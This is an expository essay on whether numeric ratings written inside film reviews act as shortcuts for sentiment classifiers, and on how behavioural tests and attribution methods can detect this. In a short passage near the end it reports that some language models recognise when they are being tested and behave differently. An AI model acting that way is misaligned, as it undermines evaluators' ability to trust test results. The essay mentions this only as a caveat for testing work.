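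There is better evidence that numbers can lead current models to depart from the words attached to them, though it comes from a task in which models give scores rather than read them. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) studied language models that grade answers against a written scale. If the scale's numbers are reversed but each level keeps its description, the grades should stay the same once converted back. Yet agreement with the original grades fell in 34 of 35 combinations of model and benchmark, and in 30 of them it fell by more than the threshold set to allow for random variation.

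*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) is closer to this case. Seven of eight models gave lower grades after seeing a previous score. But the score came with other information about the earlier grading, so the number may not have been the only cause.

When a reviewer's own score contradicts their text, the conflict is usually milder than a 1/10 after a page of praise. Abaiyan and colleagues, for example, found positive reviews with three-star ratings. Middling ratings are also the hardest to infer from prose. In *The signal is the ceiling* (2026), a language model used sports fans' comments to predict the score each fan had given in a survey. Its predictions were within one point for 93% of the fans who gave a 10, but for only 34% of those who gave a 6.

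When the model was wrong about scores from 5 to 8, it usually guessed too low. One fan who gave an event an 8 described it enthusiastically but also complained about a vendor, and the model guessed 4. If the fan had written "8/10" in the comment, that score would have contradicted the model's reading of the prose and been the better guide to the fan's opinion.

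## Whether relying on a written score is a shortcut

Researchers have called the written scores in IMDb reviews shortcuts, artifacts and spurious correlations. All three terms imply that a model relies on something it shouldn't, but researchers disagree about why it shouldn't. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 287 papers on spurious correlations. In 44% of them, the complaint was that the correlation fails on new data; in 36%, that it is irrelevant to the task; in 28%, that it is harmful; and in 18%, that a person wouldn't use it (some papers gave several reasons). Only 4% used the statistical definition, by which a correlation is spurious if it comes from coincidence or a common cause.

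These reasons often lead to the same conclusion. A model that recognises cows by the grass behind them fails on a photo of a cow on a beach, and no person would identify a cow that way. But the reasons conflict for written scores, because anyone reading "great movie, 6/10" would use the score.

### Failure on new data

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a rule that works on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data that differs systematically. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes moved, because it had learned to classify them by position.

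By this definition, using a score isn't a shortcut in itself. A rule that treats "8/10" as praise should work on any site where reviewers grade out of ten. A rule that uses only the first number also works on most IMDb reviews, but it would treat "4/5" as a bad score.

The definition depends on which new data is meant. Bell and Wang point out that no rule holds on every possible dataset, and that researchers rarely specify which datasets they mean. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) makes this dependence explicit by calling a feature spurious if it adds information about the answer during training, beyond what the core feature gives, but adds none when the model is in use. Reviewers will presumably keep grading films in their reviews, so a written score is not spurious by this definition.

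A score of "6/10" falls in the label gap, so "great movie, 6/10" is itself new data. Calling the model's answer a failure requires knowing the right label, and people may disagree about what that is. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder".

### What causes the label

Kaushik and colleagues call an association between a feature and a label spurious if a common cause produces both and the feature has no effect on the label. They test for this by changing the feature and checking whether the label still applies. For example, a film's genre may predict a review's label, but changing the genre need not change the reviewer's opinion.

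The workers who reversed the opinions in IMDb reviews sometimes changed the written score too. Kaushik and colleagues treat the workers' edits as evidence of what is causally relevant to sentiment. On that view, changing 3 stars out of 10 to 8 is a legitimate way to make a review positive.

The edits are weaker evidence than they look, because the instructions also required a coherent review. A worker who had rewritten the prose as praise would have to raise the score just to make it match. The evidence would be stronger if workers had changed only the score and other readers had then judged the review positive.

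Whether a written score is spurious also depends on where the label comes from. An IMDb label is based on the reviewer's site rating. Editing "3/10" to "8/10" in the text doesn't change that rating, because the reviewer's opinion caused both the rating and the written score. That makes the score spurious, along with "awful" and every other word in the review. If the label is a reader's judgement of the text, the score can affect it, because the reader sees the score.

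Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, notes that it is defensible to treat the label as a cause of the text, because the writer may have had the label in mind, or the text as a cause of the label, because an annotator may have to read the text to arrive at it. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, found that the two causal directions call for different training penalties to make a model ignore an irrelevant feature.

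Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Think Fast and Slow?*, tried to infer whether the review or the rating came first. They scored the sentiment of each sentence in a review and compared two averages with the star rating. If the average of all the sentences was closer, they inferred that the writer had weighed up the experience before choosing a rating. If the average of the most intense sentence and the last one was closer, they inferred that the writer had chosen the rating first and written the text to justify it. The review came first in 56% of Yelp reviews, 54% of Amazon reviews and 39% of app reviews.

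These figures are weak evidence, since the method puts every review in one of two classes and nobody asked the writers. Even stronger evidence of this kind wouldn't settle the matter for written scores, because a writer who chooses a rating only after describing the film still chooses it before typing "6/10".

### The task as intended

Pezeshkpour and colleagues define an artifact as a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but not in an ideal version of the task. They count written scores as artifacts because they assume the task is to infer sentiment from free text, presumably text that doesn't contain the answer. Given that assumption, they are right. The same reasoning led Pang and colleagues to remove ratings in 2002.

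Classifying the prose alone can be useful. Abaiyan and colleagues argue that a rating records an overall judgement while the text records details of the experience, and they recommend using the text as an independent signal. A company that already has its customers' star ratings gains little from a model that finds the same ratings in their reviews.

But the assumption fits poorly with another part of Pezeshkpour and colleagues' definition. They suggest approximating the ideal task by imagining well-trained annotators who label texts from the source the model will be used on. Real film reviews contain scores, which good annotators would read.

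Some annotators are even instructed to rely on a reviewer's score. The guidelines for *DravidianMultiModality* (2021), a dataset of video reviews in Tamil and Malayalam, convert a reviewer's stated rating into a label. On a five-point scale, 2.5 is neutral, anything above that is positive, and 4 or more is highly positive. "3/5" is therefore positive, as its equivalent, "6/10", would be.

A recent formal definition shows how much depends on the choice of task. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, compare two features by looking at pairs of examples that differ in one feature and agree in the other. For each feature, they take the pairs that differ in it and compute

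S = (share of pairs the model labels alike) − (share of pairs whose true labels are alike)

A low S means the model separates examples that belong together. The shortcut bias of the score relative to the prose is (S_prose − S_score)/2.

Suppose every review has a high or low score and favourable or unfavourable prose, and a model always follows the score. If the true label is the reviewer's rating, which the score repeats, the model makes no errors, so S_score, S_prose and the bias are all 0. If the true label is instead the opinion in the prose, the same model has an S_score of −1 and an S_prose of +1, so its bias is 1, the maximum.

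### Single words and whole texts

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that no single feature in a test of language understanding should carry any information about the label. With two labels, the probability of a positive label given any one word should be 0.5. They assume that meaning comes from combining words. "Amazing" can appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence, so a competent reader wouldn't judge a review by that word alone.

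The same argument applies to "8/10". To meet this standard, a dataset would need as many negative reviews containing "8/10" as positive ones, which real reviewers would never supply. Gardner and colleagues accept that such cues are useful for classifying reviews accurately, but they object that accuracy achieved this way doesn't demonstrate understanding.

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, reply that the argument goes too far because it applies equally to pairs of words and longer phrases, and a dataset balanced for every combination would leave a model nothing to learn. They also argue that readers need a default meaning when the context doesn't supply one. "8/10" on its own means approval, and a model that didn't know this would understand reviews less well.

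People tend to use the word "shortcut" broadly. Ravuru and Srivastava built a program that looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, and its top features for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank include groups of words such as "excellent", "awful" and "worst". Calling these words shortcuts would mean that most of the evidence people use to judge sentiment is a shortcut too.

Eisenstein responds to Gardner and colleagues by separating whether a word predicts the label from whether replacing it changes the sentiment. Suppose 80% of the sentences about pizza in a dataset are positive and 80% of those about sushi are negative. The word "pizza" then predicts a positive label, as "amazing" does. In "the pizza was amazing", replacing "amazing" with "greasy" changes the sentiment, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" doesn't. Eisenstein wants to remove only correlations like the one with "pizza". A reviewer's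 own "8/10" is more like "amazing", since replacing it with a low score would change the sentiment.

This definition seems the most sensible, but it can't be applied mechanically. As Eisenstein acknowledges, someone has to know enough about reviews to say which changes should not affect the label.

*Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) expresses this kind of test as two probabilities. The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if the feature were different. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to a text with another label would change that label to the one in question. Both are low for a director's name. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, and relying on it is a fault only if the model ignores the other words needed to predict the label.

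It is harder to say whether a written score is a shortcut. In "The plot works, the acting doesn't, 8/10", changing the score to 3 would probably change the label, so the score is necessary. In a page of praise that ends with "8/10", most readers might still think the writer liked the film after the same change. The score is relevant there but redundant, and averaging the two probabilities over many reviews would hide the difference between these cases.

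Joshi and colleagues define a feature's spuriousness as one minus its probability of sufficiency. They admit that this definition makes almost every feature in language at least slightly spurious, since context can modify any of them.

### Four difficult reviews

"IMDb says 8/10, I walked out" is negative. Changing the 8 to a 3 doesn't make the writer's opinion worse, so a model shouldn't count the number as the writer's verdict. *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (2022) treats ratings in IMDb reviews as a spurious correlation and finds them with text patterns, such as a number followed by "/10". The patterns exclude phrases like "my top 10 of", but they don't distinguish the reviewer's own score from someone else's.

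In "Photography 9/10, but the story put me to sleep", the score is the reviewer's own, but it rates only one part of the film. It should count as evidence, but less than an overall score of 9 would. A classifier would need to represent both the sentiment and its target here, and Eisenstein's toy model has a separate variable for each. A model that outputs a single probability for the whole review cannot report this distinction, though it may still represent it internally.

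A sarcastic ten, as in "10/10, best nap I've had in years", is the sort of case Gardner and colleagues have in mind. But a model that ignored the score would miss the sarcasm, which works only because 10/10 normally means the highest praise. The model has to combine that default meaning with the context that reverses it. Kaushik and colleagues list "suggesting sarcasm" among the common types of edit. In one example, a worker put "thriller-drama" in quotation marks and added "(who are they kidding?)".

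The last case compares "4/5" with "4/10". Each is the reviewer's own sincere rating of the whole film, so there is no reason to discount either. A model that treats them alike has misread the scores.

### Three faults under one name

These cases involve three faults: using a score at all, giving it too much weight relative to the prose, and misreading its size. A model can have any one of these faults without the others, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

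Tests that change or remove a score show whether a model uses it, but whether using it is a fault depends on the task. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, in which the prediction should stay the same after an irrelevant change, from sensitivity tests, in which it should change because the true label has changed. Replacing a score with the opposite extreme could be either kind of test, and neither expectation is reasonable for every review. Pezeshkpour and colleagues' BERT changed its label in 38% of reviews after this replacement, which is a 38% failure rate on an invariance test and a 62% failure rate on a sensitivity test.

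Giving a feature too much weight is closer to what people usually mean by a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies a cat with an elephant's skin texture as an elephant. Texture is a real attribute of animals, and the mistake is to ignore shape. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) measures this excess as shortcut bias, defined as a model's reliance on a feature minus the best possible classifier's reliance on it.

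In their experiments, one feature predicted the label 90% of the time and another 85%. When the less reliable feature's signal was 64 times as strong in the input, networks with hidden layers relied on it too much. A written score is also easy to extract, since it is short and takes a few standard forms. But it probably predicts an IMDb label better than the prose does, so the best possible classifier would also rely on it heavily.

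The most direct evidence of overweighting comes from Bansal and Sharma (2023), in *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*. They took IMDb reviews containing a score, replaced scores of 7, 8 and 9 with a single marker word, and deleted scores of 2, 3 and 4. The marker raised BERT's output by an average of 72 percentage points. Their preferred estimate of how much it should have raised the output was 53 points, after correcting for the tendency of high scores to appear alongside favourable prose. For DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, the figures were 66 and 55.

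BERT's accuracy on this data was 89%, about what the marker alone would give. It correctly classified only 6% of the negative reviews that had the marker and 21% of the positive reviews that lacked it, so it followed the score almost regardless of the prose. But removing the marker reduced overall accuracy to 79%, so ignoring scores would have made it worse at predicting the label.

The size of the excess is uncertain. The 72-point figure varied by about 9 points across three runs, and Bansal and Sharma say that their causal assumptions may not hold for IMDb. They assume that the text determines the label, but an IMDb label comes from the site rating. They also identified scores by the numerator and slash alone, so they counted a favourable review with "4/5" as having a low score. Some apparent conflicts between score and label may therefore be errors in reading the scale.

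That experiment can't show whether BERT misreads the size of a score, because it reduced all scores to the presence or absence of one word. Similarly, Gardner and colleagues' definition treats a feature as either present or absent, and Li and colleagues' definition allows it only as many values as there are labels. With two labels, neither definition can represent 6 as slightly better than 5, or 4 out of 5 as equal to 8 out of 10.

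The evidence on size comes mainly from the AWD-LSTM model, which barely distinguished "4 out of 5" from "4 out of 10". This is the clearest shortcut by Geirhos and colleagues' definition, because nobody would dispute the right reading. Removing scores from the training text would prevent this error, but so would teaching the model to read them properly.

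## What behavioural tests and attribution methods find and miss

A classifier that reads "4/5" as "4/10" can still do well on the IMDb test set, where few written scores are likely to be out of five. Suppose 9% of the 25,000 test reviews contain a written score, in line with the rough estimate given earlier, and one in ten of those scores is out of five. The error could then affect only 225 reviews, and misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. The real drop would be smaller, because the prose would often outweigh the score.

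The test set cannot show what the classifier does with "6/10" either, because of the label gap. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) describes this as a general problem. When a dataset has systematic gaps, a simple rule can fit the training data, and a test set from the same source has the same gaps. One of the paper's examples is a dataset for judging whether one sentence follows from another. In both the training set and the test set, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in pairs where the second sentence follows from the first, so a model can gain accuracy by answering "does not follow" whenever it sees one of them.

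Putting the middle ratings back into the test set would be of limited help. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) compared a RoBERTa classifier with the star ratings of 17,012 app reviews. The two agreed on 79.3%, and most of the disagreement was over three-star reviews, many of which were clearly positive or negative in their wording. On those reviews, the classifier may reflect the text better than the stars do. A test of how a model reads "6/10" therefore needs expected answers that don't depend on the site rating.

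### Three kinds of test for a rating string

In a behavioural test, the tester chooses the inputs, decides what answers to expect, and looks only at the outputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced CheckList, a method and software tool for writing three types of behavioural test. A minimum functionality test is a set of simple examples with obvious labels. An invariance test changes the input in a way that shouldn't affect the output. A directional expectation test makes a change that should move the output a certain way, or at least not the opposite way. Invariance and directional tests need no labels, because they compare a model's outputs with each other.

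CheckList has no tests for written scores, but it is easy to write one of each type:

| Type | Test | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "I give this film" followed by 10/10, 5/5 or 4/4, then by 1/10 or 1/5 | Positive for full marks, negative for the low scores |
| Invariance | Replace "8/10" with "8 out of 10" or "4/5" in the same review | The same label and nearly the same probability |
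| Directional expectation | Raise the numerator by one and change nothing else | The output never falls |

The directional test needs a tolerance. When Ribeiro and colleagues added praise or insults to a text, they counted a failure only if the sentiment score moved the wrong way by more than 0.1. The 2020 curve for bare scores out of ten falls at four of its ten steps, but only the fall from 1 to 2 exceeds 0.1. For written scores, a tolerance in log-odds would work better than one in probability.

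A model that ignores scores entirely fails only the first test and passes the invariance and directional tests. A model whose output jumps from 0.01 to 0.99 between scores of 5 and 6 can pass all three. To detect that a model doesn't read scores as a graded scale, the tests need a further requirement, such as a limit on how far the output may rise in one step, and someone has to choose that limit.

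One CheckList result bears on the label gap. Ribeiro and colleagues tested BERT and RoBERTa models trained on the two-way Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has no neutral examples. They gave the models plain statements such as "The company is Australian." and accepted any probability between one third and two thirds as neutral. BERT failed on 94.6% of these sentences and RoBERTa on 81.8%. The two-way model that called "Where are you going?" negative made the same kind of error.

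The tests also found faults that ordinary accuracy scores had not shown. BERT correctly classified 91.5% of the Treebank's validation sentences that contain a negation, but it failed on 84.8% of simple sentences like "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't."

Karanam and Bhargav (2026) found a similar contrast in *Metamorphic Testing for Evaluating Robustness of Sentiment Analysis Models*, where they applied four kinds of change to about 200 short reviews and gave them to a DistilBERT classifier. The classifier kept its label in 100% of cases after a synonym replacement, 98.5% after a typo and 96.5% after a change of word order, but it changed its label in only 28.5% of cases after a negation was inserted. A template inserted the negations, so some may not have reversed the review's meaning, but invariance tests alone would still have made the model look almost perfect.

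The average change in confidence after negation was 0.0145, which seems too small for a test in which more than a quarter of the labels flipped. This figure probably tracks the model's confidence in whichever label it predicted, so a move from 99% positive to 99% negative counts as no change. Tests of written scores should record the probability of a positive label instead.

### Contrast sets

CheckList's simplest tests use invented sentences, whereas contrast sets start from real test examples. People who know the task well make small edits to an example, usually to change its correct label. Unlike MiCE's edits, theirs don't depend on any model's output. A model is consistent on a set if it labels the original and every edited version correctly.

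Gardner and colleagues had experts edit 488 IMDb reviews to reverse their sentiment. In one, a viewer who was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end" became "extremely amused" and "quite happy". BERT's accuracy was 93.8% on the original reviews and 84.2% on the edited ones, and it got both versions right in 77.8% of pairs. People scored 94.3% and 93.9%, so BERT's drop wasn't simply because the edited reviews were harder to read. The results don't separate edits to scores from edits to words.

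A contrast set for scores might start with "The plot works, the acting doesn't, 8/10" and change the score to 3/10, then to 4/5 and 2/5. These edits have fairly clear labels. For 5/10 or 6/10, the editors would need to ask several readers, who might disagree. If they did, the share of readers who call the review positive would be a better target than a single label.

### A full sweep of the ten-point scale

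A sweep places every score in the same text and records the output each time. The blogger's sweep in 2020 used bare strings. A fuller one could vary three things:

- 11 scores, from 0 to 10;
- 3 spellings: "6/10", "6 out of 10" and "six out of ten";
- 5 surrounding reviews of ordinary length: strong praise, mild praise, no clear opinion, mild criticism and strong criticism.

That makes 11 × 3 × 5 = 165 inputs. Running the five reviews without a score adds five more as a baseline.

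| What changes | What stays the same | Comparisons | What they show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, by one point | Spelling and prose | 150 steps | The size of each step, any falls, and the decision threshold |
| Spelling | Score and prose | 55 groups of three | Whether the model reads "6/10" and "six out of ten" alike |
| Prose | Score and spelling | 33 groups of five | How far the prose moves the threshold |
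| Score present or absent | Prose | 165 pairs | Which score leaves the output where it was |

The last comparison identifies the score that the model treats as neutral, which may differ from the score at which its label changes. The sweep also tests whether the effects of score and prose are additive. If they are, raising the score from 4 to 8 should add the same amount to the log-odds in all five reviews.

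Real reviewers produce even those combinations that may look artificial. Abaiyan and colleagues call the two main patterns of mismatch in the tourism reviews they studied the "Conservative Rater" and the "Obligatory 5-Star". The sweep covers both, pairing warm prose with a middling score and flat prose with a high one.

Testing whether the model uses the scale requires a second sweep, over the whole-number scores from 0/5 to 5/5. This adds 6 × 3 × 5 = 90 inputs, each with an exact equivalent among the first 165. If the model uses the scale, it should treat "4/5" like "8/10" rather than "4/10".

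The 165 inputs can show where the threshold falls in an ordinary review, which bare strings can't, but they contain only five pieces of prose, so they are weak evidence about reviews in general. A larger test could take 100 real reviews that already contain a score and replace it with each of the eleven scores. Those 1,100 inputs would extend the inversion experiment on BERT to produce a curve for each review. The test would also be worth repeating on models from several training runs.

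### Which words mattered to a prediction

The sweep works only if someone already suspects that scores matter. Attribution methods could raise the suspicion in the first place, because they score every token by its influence on a prediction. The simplest use gradients, which measure how fast the output would change if a token's embedding moved slightly. Integrated gradients, a common refinement, start from a neutral baseline b, such as a row of blanks, and move in small steps to the real embedding x. The token's score is

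(x − b) × (average gradient along the way),

added up over all the numbers in the embedding. The averaging matters for scores. If a classifier gives almost the same output to every score from 7 to 10, the gradient at 8 may be close to zero even though the 8 decided the label.

Pezeshkpour and colleagues tested how often attribution methods pick out a written score. For each of their 100 IMDb test reviews, they listed the five tokens that each method ranked as most influential on BERT's prediction and checked for a number from 1 to 10. The five tokens included such a number in 64% of reviews with gradients and 78% with integrated gradients, compared with the 1.7% expected from random choice.

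Other methods look for the source of a prediction in the training data. In one illustration, the test review is "great movie, 6/10" and an influential training review contains "Rating 8/10". A list of influential reviews doesn't show what they have in common, so the new methods also pick out the important words within them. The six versions of these methods found a number in 48% to 99% of cases.

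The 99% is the best of six results and probably too optimistic. The method that produced it ranks training reviews by similarity to the test review, then finds the words that best separate the most similar from the least similar. Reviews with a score may resemble other reviews with a score, whether or not the score decided the label. The same word-finding step with a different measure of influence gave the 48%. All 100 test reviews also contained a score, which made scores easier to find. Pezeshkpour and colleagues say the biggest caveat to their approach is that it needs a suitable set of examples.

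A user study by Pezeshkpour and colleagues shows how much harder it is to find misleading clues when people don't know what they are looking for. The researchers altered IMDb training reviews in one of three ways. They inserted neutral adjectives into positive reviews, replaced names in positive reviews with one of six common first names, or made male pronouns appear only in positive reviews and female ones only in negative reviews. Nine graduate students then examined reviews the model had misclassified, using a different attribution method for each kind of clue. They could also enter their own text and see the model's output.

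| What the students saw | Clues found | Texts tried on the model | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influential training reviews | 3.7% | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Integrated gradients on the test review | 31.6% | 22.1 | 8.2 |
| Important words in influential training reviews | 47.0% | 28.6 | 10.1 |

Even with the best method, the students found fewer than half of the clues, although they knew that certain words were misleading the model. Only nine people took part, so the difference between 31.6% and 47.0% is uncertain. The students who did better also tried more texts on the model, so some of their success may have come from behavioural testing. The two approaches work well together because an attribution method can suggest which words might be misleading the model, and editing the text can check whether they are.

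### Checking the methods on a planted shortcut

Nobody knows for certain which tokens in a real review decided BERT's label, so it is hard to tell when an attribution method is wrong. Bastings and colleagues avoided this problem with their invented tokens, which they knew the model relied on. In one version, two tokens appeared in the same text and their order determined the label. That version resembles a written score more closely than a single token would, because "3" signals a bad review only when "out of 10" follows it.

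They measured precision, the share of the planted tokens that a method ranked at the top. For a two-token shortcut, a precision of 0.5 could mean the method found one of the two every time. The first column below shows the results from Filippova and Ebert's summary, for BERT on short Treebank sentences. The other two columns are for IMDb reviews, which are about ten times longer.

| Method | BERT, Treebank | BERT, IMDb | LSTM, IMDb |
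|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| Gradient times input | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| LIME | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

LIME repeatedly hides random words and fits a simple model to the changes in output. The best method for BERT was the worst for the LSTM, a relative of the network in the 2020 sweep. Small changes in settings also mattered. On the Treebank sentences, integrated gradients fell from 0.71 to 0.10 with a different baseline and probabilities instead of log-odds. Each result comes from a single trained model, so small differences between methods may not mean much.

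These results also cast doubt on the 64% that Pezeshkpour and colleagues found for gradients. They averaged the gradient over all the numbers in an embedding, which lets positive and negative values cancel out. Bastings and colleagues found that this version did poorly on BERT, with a precision of about 0.4, while the length of the gradient had a precision of at least 0.87 in all nine of their tests. A better setting might well have found more of the written scores.

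Planted tokens are an easy case in another way, because the testers knew which shortcut to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) found that three types of explanation were ineffective when the user didn't know the misleading signal beforehand, especially if the signal was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Feature attribution also sometimes pointed to a signal the model did not use. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) gives a more positive assessment of some methods. A written score should be among the easier signals to recognise, since it is short, visible and familiar.

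Even a perfect ranking of tokens would show only that the score mattered. If "8" is the top token in a review, the model may have read it as very good, as slightly better than 7, or as "not one of the low numbers". Ranking by gradient length also doesn't show whether the token made the output more positive or more negative. Measuring how the output changes from one score to the next requires changing the score in the review and comparing the outputs.

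### Two rules that pass the same tests

Behavioural tests also have a limit, which more careful testing can reduce but not remove. For example, one rule for turning a score r out of ten into log-odds might place the score on a number line and compute 2 × (r − 5.5), while another might look it up in a table of eight stored values and return 0 for anything else.

| Score | Number line | Lookup table |
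|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −9, −7, −5, −3 | −9, −7, −5, −3 |
| 5 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 | +1 | 0 |
| 6.5 | +2 | 0 |
| 7, 8, 9, 10 | +3, +5, +7, +9 | +3, +5, +7, +9 |

A rule that looks up each score in a table and a rule that places it on a number line can agree on every score that has labels in the IMDb data. No test that uses only those scores can tell the two rules apart, however many reviews it includes. Adding 5 and 6 separates them, but a longer table could store the number line's values for those scores, −1 and +1, and the tester would then need to try a score like 6.5. For any finite list of scores, some table gives the same results as the number line.

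*Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (2025) notes that testers can never be sure of a system they see only from outside unless they make strong assumptions, such as a limit on its number of internal states. The test with "37/50" suggested earlier relies on a similar assumption, that the network hasn't memorised rare scores.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the number of random tests needed to meet a fault at least once as ln(1/η)/ε, where ε is the share of inputs the fault affects and η is the probability of missing it that the tester accepts. To have a 95% chance of meeting a fault that affects one review in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 randomly chosen reviews. No number is enough if the test data contains no inputs that trigger the fault. Srivastava's example is a self-driving car whose test data includes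 little snow and whose owner lives where it snows all the time. A film-review classifier has much the same problem if its test data includes few scores out of five and it is used on a site where everyone rates that way.

Choosing inputs deliberately is far more efficient, but the tester has to think of the right ones. In a study by Ribeiro and colleagues, 18 people spent two hours testing a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help tested 3.2 kinds of ability on average and found 2.2 serious bugs. Those with CheckList's list of abilities and templates tested 7.8 kinds and found 6.2 bugs. The list has ten entries, including negation, names and the order of events, but none about numbers, so someone who followed it closely might never change a score. Automatic searches depend less on the tester's imagination, and MiCE found edited scores without instructions to look for them.

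Passing a behavioural test is therefore weaker evidence than failing one. Gardner and colleagues write that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power", so they can show that a model draws the line between labels in the wrong place, but not that it draws it correctly. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly describe models that passed their simplest fairness tests as merely "not unfair enough to fail".

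### What changing the activations could add

The number line and the lookup table differ internally even where their outputs match. In principle, researchers can tell them apart by changing a model's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such work, treats this kind of intervention as the step from correlational to causal evidence.

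The basic experiment would be to run the classifier on a review with "8/10", save the activations at the "8", and insert them at the "4" when the classifier reads the same review with "4/10". If the output rises to the level for 8, those activations carry the score. Researchers could also look for a direction along which the activations for 1 to 10 lie in order, then push the activations for 4, 5 and 6 the same distance along it. The output should change by a similar amount each time if the classifier uses a number line, but if it uses a lookup table, the output should not change until the activations resemble those of another stored score. To test whether the classifier takes the scale into account, researchers could swap the activations at the final number between "4/5" and "4/10" and check whether the output changes accordingly.

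None of this would be conclusive, because an intervention may find one route through the network and miss others that do the same job, and components that normally do little can compensate for one that researchers have disabled. The GPT-2 study described earlier is another reason for caution, since removing a neat ordering of the years hardly affected the model's performance. Barez and colleagues also point out that this work is slow and expensive, and that people who use a model through a company's service usually can't see its activations.

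*Position* (2026), which argues for behavioural tests, sensibly suggests using them to find a pattern and then studying the model's internals to explain how the model produces it. For written scores, a sweep would identify the steps worth explaining.

### Testing current language models from outside

For most users of current models, behavioural tests are the only option. CheckList's invariance and directional tests are examples of what software testers call metamorphic relations, which are rules that link two outputs. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) applied 36 such relations to four tasks, including sentiment analysis, and ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (Terragni, 2026), the models failed 18% of tests on average and up to 80% for some relations.

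When the team checked 937 of those failures by hand, only about 62% were real. The rest were false alarms, often because an edit had changed the meaning of the text. If 62% holds for all the tests, the real failure rate was about 11%. Those models are now old, so the rate is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026, but false alarms are a problem when testing any model. Tests based on relations between scores should produce fewer of them than tests based on paraphrases, because 4/5 equals 8/10 by arithmetic, even if some reviewers use the two scales a little differently.

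Barez and colleagues describe further reasons to be careful with tests of current models. One is contamination, since a model trained on much of the web may have seen the test data. The IMDb reviews and their ratings have been public since 2011, so a model that does well on them may be relying partly on memory. Newly written reviews would be better for a sweep. Another reason is that some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that good behaviour during testing can't establish what such a model would do elsewhere.

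That worry is mainly about safety tests, and a model has no obvious reason to hide how it reads film reviews. But if a model saw all eleven versions of a review in one conversation, the pattern could lead it to space its answers evenly. Each version should be tested several times, in a separate conversation each time, because the same input can produce different answers. The results apply only to the model and instructions tested. Terragni recommends rerunning the tests whenever either one changes, which would cost very little for 165 short reviews.

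## Ways to make a model read the score by degrees

A classifier whose output jumps between two neighbouring scores learned that jump from its labels, so most remedies change the training text or the labels. The others give the model the score as a number or replace the classifier with a prompted language model. Several remedies have good published results on sentiment in general, but none of the studies below measured how the output changed from one written score to the next.

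### Deleting the score

In *Seeing stars*, Pang and Lee (2005) automatically removed explicit rating indicators from every review because they wanted a program to infer a film critic's rating from the prose. A model trained on such text can't copy the rating or mistake "4/5" for "4/10", but it also doesn't learn to read scores by degrees, because the text contains none.

A review's prose still expresses degrees of approval after the score is removed, though coarsely. Pang and Lee read pairs of reviews by the same critic, with the scores removed, and judged which was more favourable or whether they were equal. They were right about every pair at least a star and a half apart, 83% of pairs a full star apart and 69% of pairs half a star apart. Guessing would give 33%. Half a star out of five is one point out of ten, so even careful readers often miss the difference between a 5 and a 6 when they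 can't see the score.

Deleting scores also discards evidence that the reviewer meant to give. Pang and Lee cite the critic Dennis Schwartz, who warned that a review might leave out an overall impression "which I hope to capture in the grade". The loss in accuracy is unknown. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues removed scores from test reviews, 9% of BERT's predictions flipped, but that model had been trained on reviews with their scores intact. A fair test would compare a classifier trained on reviews with scores to one trained on reviews without them.

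Anyone who deletes scores from the training reviews should also delete them from the reviews the model will classify. Otherwise a pretrained model may still react to "8/10" because of what it learned from general text, and fine-tuning won't have corrected that reaction.

### Training on rewritten reviews

Kaushik and colleagues added the reviews their workers had rewritten to reverse the sentiment to the training data, hoping a model would learn which parts of a review determine its sentiment. They paid $0.65 for each rewrite, which took about five minutes. The table shows accuracy on the original and rewritten test reviews for BERT and for a BiLSTM, a smaller recurrent network that reads text in both directions.

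| Training reviews | BiLSTM, originals | BiLSTM, rewrites | BERT, originals | BERT, rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 originals | 79.3% | 55.7% | 87.4% | 82.2% |
| 1,700 rewrites | 62.5% | 89.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% |
| 1,700 of each | 81.5% | 92.0% | 88.5% | 95.1% |
| 3,400 originals | 80.4% | 59.6% | 90.2% | 86.1% |

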